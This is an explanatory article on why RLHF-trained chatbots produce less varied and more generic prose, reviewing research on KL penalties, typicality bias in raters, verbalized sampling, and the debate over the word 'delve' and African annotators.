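GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer first chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor *z*. It then replaces the reward of every good answer *y* with

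*R*(*z*) + β(log π₀(*z*) − log π₀(*y*)).

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the tied example with the river as the anchor, the thief would get a bonus of β ln 6, or about 0.09 at β = 0.05. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels π₀(*y*), so every good answer has the same probability as the anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

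To test this, they asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave either number the same reward if the format was right. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

The more relevant test used open-ended requests from real users. Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, was trained on 10,000 WildChat conversations with a learned reward model, and then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate set. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

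| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA with forward KL | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

MARA raised quality and variety of wording together, but the evidence that it produced more ideas is weaker. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so even the gap between 3.88 and 4.62 is only about two standard errors of the difference. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, was no higher than with ordinary training and stayed below the starting model's.

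One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual answers, not of the ideas readers notice in them. If a thousand good answers use the river and ten use the thief, giving each answer the same probability still makes the river 100 times as likely.

The table also shows that real training can end far from the theoretical optimum. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the training reward from 10.94 to about 15 but hardly changed the number of distinct answers. The formula describes the result of training until no further improvement is possible, and developers usually stop much earlier.

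### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Since e^(*R*(*y*)/β) is never zero, the optimal model gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give.

The mathematics is right, but nonzero probability is a poor measure of variety. If the river is 22,000 times as likely as the thief, someone who asked for a metaphor fifty times would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing the thief. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however they were trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small. By this standard, a chatbot could give every user the same answer for a year without having collapsed. Users care how many different answers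 they would see in a realistic number of attempts.

A large enough β preserves whatever variety the reference model had, but the reward then has almost no effect. As β grows, e^(*R*(*y*)/β) approaches 1 for every answer, so the chatbot's probabilities approach the reference model's.

### Biases from the reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already traced part of the problem to the reference model. In their first example, 51% of raters prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other. A model that maximizes reward with no penalty always gives the majority's answer. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal model matches the raters, giving the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. At β = 0.01, it would give the majority's answer about 55 times as often as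 the other.

Real reference models are much more likely to give some answers than others, and the KL penalty carries this imbalance over to the chatbot. If raters are evenly split between two answers but the reference model gives one 99 times as often as the other, the optimal chatbot does too. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for extreme cases, in which a minority's preference has almost no effect on the chatbot's answers. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model matches human preferences perfectly, so better ratings alone wouldn't prevent it.

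They also looked for such imbalances in practice by sampling two responses to the same prompt and comparing their probabilities under Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. One response was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, because a text's probability is a product with one factor per token (a word or part of a word) and shrinks quickly as the text grows. This makes the measurement hard to apply to generic prose. A short river metaphor may be far more probable than a long one, but we can't infer from that how often the model uses river metaphors overall.

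Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers, so that the optimum depends only on the rewards. In its pure form, this made OPT-1.3B, another open model, produce gibberish. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is token by token, reached 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary penalty. The method failed because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to give them low scores.

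A revised version applies the bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. It reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This measure compares pairs of responses, so a lower score doesn't show that users would see more ideas. The failed version shows why developers can't simply discard the reference model.

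Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that keeps the chatbot close to the reference model and one that spreads its probability across more responses. The models wrote more varied text, with less damage to quality than the usual method, sampling at a higher temperature. They did best at moderate settings, well short of matching the proportions in the raters' preferences, perhaps because some disagreement among raters is noise.

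### A feedback loop during training

The optimum describes the end of training but not the route to it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route and place the cause in the first term of the objective, the average reward. Their argument concerns how fast each answer gains ground. If *p*_*i* is the current probability of answer *i*, and *a*_*i* is its reward minus the model's current average reward, then the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

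d/d*t* log(*p*_*i* / *p*_*j*) = *p*_*i* *a*_*i* − *p*_*j* *a*_*j*.

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. A model learns only from the answers it samples, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one of the same quality.

In the earlier example with 60% river, 10% thief and 30% poor answers, the average reward is 0.7, and both metaphors score 0.3 above it. The update is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the river and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the thief. The river's lead therefore grows, which gives it an even larger share of later updates, although the two metaphors have identical rewards.

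Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say that this equation holds regardless of KL regularization and that collapse is inevitable. Their proof covers only the case where training maximizes average reward alone. A KL penalty adds a pull back toward the reference model's ratio, which is why the optimum in the tied case stays at 6 to 1. They acknowledge elsewhere that the penalty opposes collapse. The loop also weakens as the poor answers disappear, because the good answers then barely beat the average, and it stops if all answers get the same reward.

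With a weak penalty, though, the loop may carry a model far past the reference ratio before the penalty has much effect. This would help explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but the others settled on 2. Those others can't have reached the optimum, which would have kept 1 more likely than 2. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also fits this account. According to its analysis, standard algorithms inevitably lose diversity without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty doesn't increase diversity.

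To break the loop, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. They tested this with a small Google model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions. Compared with ordinary training, the share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The ordinary runs included a KL penalty, so the penalty hadn't been enough to keep the solutions varied.

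These gains are much larger than MARA's on open-ended requests, but they come from puzzles, where a program can check whether two solutions are the same. In prose, two river metaphors will almost never match word for word, so a program that counted exact texts would treat each as unique and leave their relative rewards unchanged. To apply the method to prose, developers would need a reliable way to group answers by idea.

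### What experiments on RLHF found

Early experimental evidence that RLHF reduces variety comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using SFT and then RLHF with β = 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT alone. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

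Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that RLHF had pushed the model toward a particular style. The reward model alone wasn't enough to cause this. Using it only to select the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model produced summaries that were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so.

The study has limits as evidence about chatbots. Its initial experiments on general instructions found no meaningful loss of variety, though it suggests that its measures may have worked poorly on long answers. It also found that raising β reduced variety further, although a larger β should move the model back toward the more varied SFT model.

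The ratio formula allows this in some cases. In the example where the thief scores higher and the river is more familiar, variety is greatest at β = 0.056 and falls as the penalty gets stronger. But Kirk and colleagues left the cause of the lost variety to future research, and in other experiments a stronger penalty preserved more variety, as expected. In *SuperHF* (2023), which used a related training method, a LLaMA model trained without a penalty gave very similar completions, while one trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.35 stayed almost as varied as the base model and earned slightly lower rewards. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased variety and lowered the reward score.

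Later work suggests that reward accounts for a smaller share of the loss. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so they couldn't detect any variety that SFT had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also measured the base model, and found that SFT alone removed 62% of its variety in one line of models and 38% in another. Preference training then removed less in the first line, because less variety remained. SFT has no reward to maximize, so neither the ratio formula nor the feedback loop can explain the variety lost at that stage.

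### Which answer wins

Reward maximization is a good explanation of why one model's answers might become less varied after SFT, but it doesn't explain why the surviving answer compares time to a river. Under the same formula, if the reward model scored a glacier slightly higher and the reference model didn't make it much less likely, the chatbot would compare time to a glacier in nearly every answer. Readers would soon find that repetitive, but it wouldn't be the commonplace prose they complain about now.

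Maximizing reward under a KL penalty also doesn't explain by itself why different companies' chatbots converge. If two companies' reward models scored answers in unrelated ways, training would push their chatbots toward different answers. For the chatbots to converge, the reward models must give high scores to similar answers, or the reference models must already produce the same answer most often. A shared style also needs a common source, but a weak one could be enough. Even a small scoring advantage for "not X but Y", like the one Peng and colleagues found in some reward models, could become a conspicuous habit after training.

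Generic prose could therefore have a cause that is hard to notice in any single comparison. For example, if raters even slightly prefer familiar wording, maximizing reward would turn that into a strong preference for the most familiar answer.

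## Raters' liking for familiar wording: the HelpSteer test

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar wording and that this typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse.

This explanation, unlike the averaging one, doesn't depend on raters disagreeing. More accurate reward models wouldn't help because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, one that estimated raters' preferences perfectly could reproduce their bias.

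### Why raters might prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on cognitive psychology. The *mere-exposure effect* is people's tendency to like things more the more often they encounter them. Research on *processing fluency* suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. They also cite the availability heuristic, which makes things seem more likely when they are easy to remember, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they expect.

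A stock phrase should benefit from all of these effects, since a rater has seen it many times, reads it easily and finds nothing in it to question. But the psychological studies predate chatbots, so they didn't measure how strong the effect is when a paid rater compares two answers.

To find out, the researchers needed a measure of how familiar an answer is. They used the probability that a base model gives it, because pretraining teaches a base model to predict a vast amount of ordinary text. They then wrote the reward as

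*R*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*) + ε,

where *q*(*y*) is the true quality of answer *y* and π₀(*y*) is its probability under the base model. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The number α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters care only about quality, and if it is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers earns a higher reward.

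### The estimate from HelpSteer

HelpSteer is a public dataset of chatbot answers that raters scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

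The researchers measured each answer's probability with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and GLM 4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. Chance would almost never produce values so far from zero.

An earlier draft of *Verbalized Sampling* converts these estimates into odds. When one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score are 1.42 times as high with Llama's probabilities and 1.47 times as high with GLM's. This means it gets the higher score about 59% of the time instead of 50%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference, the estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

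The draft also reports a broader but weaker check. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from 52% to 62%. These pairs weren't matched on anything, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. The rates were lowest for summaries judged by people, at 52% to 56%, and were 58% to 60% for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments. If the check does measure a bias toward familiar wording, replacing human raters with models is unlikely to remove it.

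### How the bias sharpens a model's answers

The consequences for a trained chatbot follow from the optimum derived above, *G*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*. If we insert the new reward, the typicality term contributes a factor of e^(α log π₀(*y*)/β), which is the same as π₀(*y*)^(α/β). It combines with the π₀(*y*) already in the formula to give

*G*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^γ e^(*q*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

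where ∝ means "is proportional to". If two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio raised to the power γ. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, as in the earlier case of tied rewards. With any positive α, γ is greater than 1 and the common answer gains on the rare one.

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so a 2 to 1 preference in the base model becomes 2^6.7 to 1, or about 104 to 1. If the base model compares time to a river six times as often as to a thief, the optimal chatbot does so about 160,000 times as often. A weaker KL penalty strengthens the effect. At β = 0.05, γ is 12.4 and the 2 to 1 preference becomes about 5,400 to 1.

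Typicality bias would explain which of several good answers a chatbot ends up giving, which reward maximization doesn't predict. It would be the one the base model was already most likely to give. The bias could also explain why different companies' chatbots converge, provided their base models were likely to give similar answers and their raters share the bias.

The figure of 104 to 1 is only an illustration, however, because the researchers fitted α to the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If two answers each have *n* tokens, the difference in their averages is 1/*n* of the difference in their totals, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(*n*β). The 2 to 1 preference would then become about 3 to 1 for answers of ten tokens and would hardly change for answers of a hundred.

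The odds from HelpSteer give a more reliable estimate. As in the previous section, training at β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and 1.42^10 is about 33. If one answer is more typical than another by one standard deviation, the optimal chatbot would multiply the odds of giving it over the other by about 33. This assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' odds and that training reaches the optimum. The effect is still large for a bias that changes the result of about one comparison in eleven.

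The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same, although SFT usually comes between them. If SFT has changed which answers are most likely, the bias still pushes the chatbot toward the base model's most likely answers, but the effects of the bias and the reference model no longer combine into a single exponent.

Like MARA, the formula applies to exact wordings, not ideas. If a base model compares time to a river 60% of the time, in a thousand equally likely wordings, and to a thief 10% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings, each thief wording is about 17 times as likely as each river wording. With γ = 2, the thief comparison would become nearly three times as common as the river comparison. Typicality bias should therefore favor stock phrases more than common ideas. That fits an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a chatbot answers five requests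 for a joke about coffee with the same joke, word for word, about coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged.

### Familiar, or just better written?

HelpSteer's raters evidently preferred more predictable answers when correctness was equal, but familiarity may not have been the reason. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clear while the other rambles or has clumsy grammar. Raters should find the clear one more helpful, and a base model will usually assign it a higher probability, because most of the text it learned from is grammatical and coherent. So α probably measures both a liking for familiar wording and a reasonable liking for good writing.

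Length could contribute too. Words tend to become easier to predict as a text goes on, which raises the average predictability of long answers, and raters may prefer long answers for other reasons.

The formula also assumes that reward rises steadily with log-probability, however predictable the text becomes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research suggesting that quality falls when text is either very improbable or very predictable. Improbable text is often incoherent, but human writing isn't the most probable text. If many of the HelpSteer pairs contrast a clumsy answer with a competent one, the estimate of α would be positive even if raters didn't care about familiarity, or preferred the less predictable of two competent answers.

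A stricter test would match answers on clarity, coherence and length as well as correctness. Researchers could start with the matched pairs of creative texts in *Beyond Correctness* and check whether people chose the more probable text in each pair. They should also separate the results by raters' expertise, since general readers and trained writers disagreed in the study of celebrated authors. If only some people have the bias, developers could reduce it by hiring different raters.

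When developers use a chatbot as a rater, its training to write predictable text might also lead it to prefer such text, which would make its successors even more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign of this. Post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed which answers they preferred as judges. Models may still have a bias from pretraining, but this result suggests that the bias doesn't grow much each time a chatbot rates answers for the next one.

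### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues used their theory to design *verbalized sampling*, a way around mode collapse that needs no further training. If a chatbot always gives the most typical response, it will answer every request for a joke about coffee with the same joke. But if the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, the most typical response is a varied set. A program can then pick one of the five at random, using the stated probabilities as weights.

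If a fully collapsed model returns the same list every time, picking at random from a list without probabilities gives each item an equal chance, however common or rare it was in the base model. Stated probabilities could, in theory, restore the base model's proportions if they were accurate. When the researchers asked directly for the name of a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' actual frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text.

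For creative writing, the researchers compared three kinds of request with the same total number of answers. They scored variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, expressed as a percentage. The earlier draft of *Verbalized Sampling* gives these averages across models:

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
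| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as single requests, though a Claude model rated the quality slightly lower. Just asking for a plain list achieved 59% of the gain in variety for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

Human judges found a similar pattern for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The corresponding scores for stories were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the plain list hardly helped. The story scores are the best evidence that adding probabilities increases variety, but each comparison used only a few dozen pairs from a single model.

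The number of answers requested at once also affects how varied they are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts that ask for one or two answers at a time with a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. The latter produced the most varied set.

One likely reason is that answers to separate requests can repeat one another, whereas a model writing a single list can avoid repeating earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues requested plain lists of only five answers each, so longer lists might have come closer to verbalized sampling.

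These results are weak evidence about the cause of mode collapse. Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it wouldn't confirm the typicality bias theory that inspired it. Lists work because the trained model can still produce the alternatives, and that would be true whether typicality bias, tied rewards or something else had made them rare.

The more informative experiment measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling raised the post-DPO score to about 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's score.

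The base model's score may be inflated, because off-topic text also counts as varied. Still, about 70% of the total drop came before any preference training. Typicality bias works through preference labels, so it could explain that part only indirectly, if the SFT demonstrations came from chatbots that had already learned the bias. The later fall from 20.8% to 10.8% fits the theory better, but reward maximization without a bias toward familiar text could also have caused it.

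### Rare words and hard sentences

If a liking for familiar text dominated training, chatbots would write in common phrases and simple constructions. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that recent frontier models often do the opposite. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine frontier or near-frontier models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and from several small open models. They counted features that psychologists associate with difficult reading, such as long stacks of nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and pairs of words that never occur together in a large reference collection.

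To separate wording from content, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. Almost all the frontier models' original sentences had more of these unattested word pairs than their paraphrases, and less predictable word sequences overall.

Machine translation favors common wording, so we would expect some difference for any text, but the difference was small or absent for the Llama models and Olmo 3's base model. Within the Olmo family, it was larger in the ordinary chatbot than in the base model, and largest in the version trained to reason before answering, where it was as large as in the frontier models. Post-training can therefore make word choices less typical, even though it makes answers more alike.

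The comparison with people is weaker because the human texts were essays by American school students. All nine frontier models used rare word sequences more often than the students did, but experienced adult writers might too.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't penalize prose that is hard to read. Limits on the length of a model's working text may also favor compression. To test whether such pressure could affect grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model dropped the optional word "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, at every strength of the length penalty. It also began dropping "that" in constructions it wasn't trained on, but it adopted only one of four unrelated kinds of shortening.

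In the control runs, which had neither penalty, both versions of a sentence earned the same reward, but by the end different runs used the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. This resembles the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which chance differences grow during training. A model can therefore come to strongly favor one wording even when no rater prefers it.

The experiment is a proof of concept. It used one small model and an artificial task, so we can't tell from it whether the companies' training has the same effect. The habit seems correctable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

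Clark and colleagues also did not test how hard people found the text. An eye-tracking study reported in Sciencenews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* found that readers' eyes rested more briefly on AI-generated versions than on the human originals. The AI versions had shorter sentences and fewer long words. Bækgaard, one of the researchers, thought the eye movements were more consistent with skimming. Typicality bias would predict easy text that people skim, so the evidence on difficulty is mixed and may depend on the model and the task.

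The rare phrases don't refute typicality bias, because different parts of training can have different effects. Preference training may favor a familiar idea while reinforcement learning on mathematics and code favors compressed sentences. A chatbot could then compare time to a river in every answer and still phrase the comparison oddly. But typicality bias can't be the main explanation for every feature of shared style.

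The sharpening formula does not easily explain some of the best-known habits. Suppose a base model uses "not X but Y" in one of every ten places where it would fit, and a plainer wording in the other nine. With γ = 2, the ratio of 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 81, so the construction should become rarer. Typicality bias can make a construction or a word more common only where it is already the most likely choice. For the bias to spread an uncommon word, raters would have to find that word much more familiar than its frequency in the base model's general training text would suggest.

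## The word "delve" and the English of African raters

Chatbots overuse "delve", a word that is rare in general text. Typicality bias could explain this if developers hired raters in places where people often write the word.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in PubMed, a public database of biomedical abstracts. "Delves" appeared about once in five million words in 2020 and was 68 times as common by the first months of 2024, probably because scientists had begun to write with ChatGPT. When the researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts for about 10,000 papers, it used "delves" 183 times per million words.

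"Delve" became controversial on April 7, 2024, when the American investor Paul Graham posted that the word's appearance in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Ugwuanyi (2026) recounts the dispute in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*.

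On April 16, Alex Hern offered an explanation in a *Guardian* column. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States. Workers in Africa had helped train chatbots, and he inferred that their examples had produced "an AI system that writes slightly like an African".

Even if Hern is right about how common "delve" is, he could be wrong about its effect on chatbots. His inference holds only if enough of the workers came from places where the word is common and favored it in their work.

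### How often Nigerians write "delve"

Some evidence supports the claim about frequency. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found that "delve" was about four times as common in a collection of written Nigerian English as in a much larger American one. But this figure is based on five occurrences among 400,000 pairs of adjacent words, so one or two writers could account for it.

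Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian countries and territories, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana weren't near the top. He concludes that corpus evidence doesn't support Hern's claim. That conclusion goes a little too far, because Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigerians could use the word less than Malaysians but still more than Americans. The ranking does show that there is no good reason to single out Africa.

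Chatbots may also have affected the ranking. The phrase appeared 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A country could therefore rank high partly because its journalists adopted chatbots early.

Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and other overused words in the International Corpus of English, which contains samples of English from many countries. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because most samples contain only about a million words. In the other collections they examined, "delve" appeared one to four times per million words, so a national sample might contain only a few uses, and a fourfold difference between two countries would be hard to detect.

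### Where the raters came from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. In a similar survey of 21 people for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

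These surveys are small and neither covers ChatGPT, so they can't rule out a large African workforce. Africans did some of the industry's work. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) describes a platform run by Scale AI and popular with young Kenyans, where the jobs included copywriting, labeling media and training AI models. But nobody has published how many Africans compared answers for the leading chatbots, or how much of that work involved judging prose.

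Meta did not disclose the number or demographics of the people who labeled data for its Llama 2 models, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data.

Developers also selected workers in ways that might weaken the influence of dialect. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a test of grammar, reading and writing style, which candidates could continue only if they scored 90% on the first part. Another test asked them to grade and rank answers, and to pass they had to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with researchers' rankings. Raters hired this way should have tastes closer to the developers' than their compatriots typically do. Slight preferences for particular words could still survive, since nobody was screening for them.

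### A Kenyan education

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, the writer Marcus Olang offers a different explanation for the resemblance. He wrote the essay after a client returned a proposal, saying it sounded like ChatGPT and asking for "a more human touch". Olang agrees that his prose shares many features with a chatbot's, including balanced sentences, groups of three, and connecting words such as "furthermore" and "moreover".

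Olang traces these habits to the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam that could decide which high school a child attended. Pupils had forty minutes to write a composition. Teachers taught them to open with a proverb, organize the essay strictly and show off a wide vocabulary. Pupils memorized lists of "wow words", so a character in a story "strode purposefully" instead of walking. He says this style descends from the English that British officials and missionaries brought to Kenya.

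He thinks chatbots learned the style from the books, academic papers, encyclopedias and legal documents in their training text, much of which follows the formal conventions that Kenyan schools teach. He doesn't claim that Kenyan raters passed it on. On his account, ChatGPT could resemble a Kenyan writer even if no Kenyan had ever rated its answers.

If this were the whole explanation, base models should already have the habits, because they learn from that text in pretraining. But schooling could also affect chatbots through the raters. People who once earned marks for impressive vocabulary may reward it when they compare two answers. They could do so even if they don't say "delve" in everyday conversation, as long as they associate words like it with good writing.

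This version of the explanation is about formality more than dialect. Schools in many countries reward elaborate vocabulary, so Filipino, Bangladeshi or American raters might prefer it too.

### Where overused words could enter

Before looking for a cause, Juzek and Ward compiled a list of overused words. They found words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and removed those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They kept 50, then checked which of these ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more often than human scientists did. Twenty-one remained, including four forms of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and "underscores".

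They considered several possible sources: the pretraining text, the examples used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the request for scientific prose, and human feedback. Pretraining text seemed an unlikely source, because the words were far rarer in preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

To test the role of architecture, they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share the same design. They measured each version's uncertainty on abstracts by people and by ChatGPT, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. The base model scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, while the chat model scored 1.051 and 0.886, respectively. Post-training had thus made ChatGPT's kind of prose more predictable to Llama than human prose.

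This suggests that post-training is responsible, but it doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The scores also cover whole abstracts, so features other than the 21 words may have caused the difference.

The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, about 58% preferred the version without the words. In the other pairs, about 52% preferred the version with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

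These results don't support the idea that raters like "delve", even though "delve into" is relatively common in Indian news. But by 2024 some participants may have recognized the word as a sign of ChatGPT, which raters in 2022 couldn't have done. The researchers also forced ChatGPT to insert words that didn't always suit the content, which may have made those abstracts worse.

### The experiment with mostly African participants

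Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), did not force words into the text. It compared the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model, with the "instruct" version, which is the same model after post-training. Each version received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and continued them. The table lists the five words that rose most, and "underscore", which came sixth.

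| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Instruct version, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| nuance (as a verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |

The largest percentages are unreliable because 0.6 uses per million means only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" also made the top twenty, apparently because a few abstracts were about radar and the instruct version stayed on topic better. But the overall pattern is strong. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

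The base model used these words less than the instruct version did, which is a problem for Olang's explanation, at least for these words. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human feedback because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. Their comparison can't test this assumption, since the instruct version had gone through both instruction tuning and preference training.

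They therefore tested whether people prefer text with more of these words. The instruct version wrote 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and the researchers scored each abstract by how many of the rising words it contained, giving more weight to those that had risen most. They then selected 30 pairs of abstracts with the same keywords and similar lengths but very different scores. They had already discarded any abstract containing one of the 21 words from their first study, because the public had grown wary of those words. As a result, no participant saw the word "delve", though the experiment is often relevant to arguments about it.

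The researchers used the recruitment site Prolific to hire 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Ninety percent were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person judged 20 of the pairs, mixed with attention checks and English tests.

The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, most for failing the attention checks and the rest for reading implausibly fast or finishing too few items. Of the remaining 4,039 ratings, 52.4% favored the word-heavy abstract and 47.6% the other.

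The exclusions make the data cleaner but the participants less typical of real raters. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried workers may use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the people they removed for rushing may have been the most likely to show the effect.

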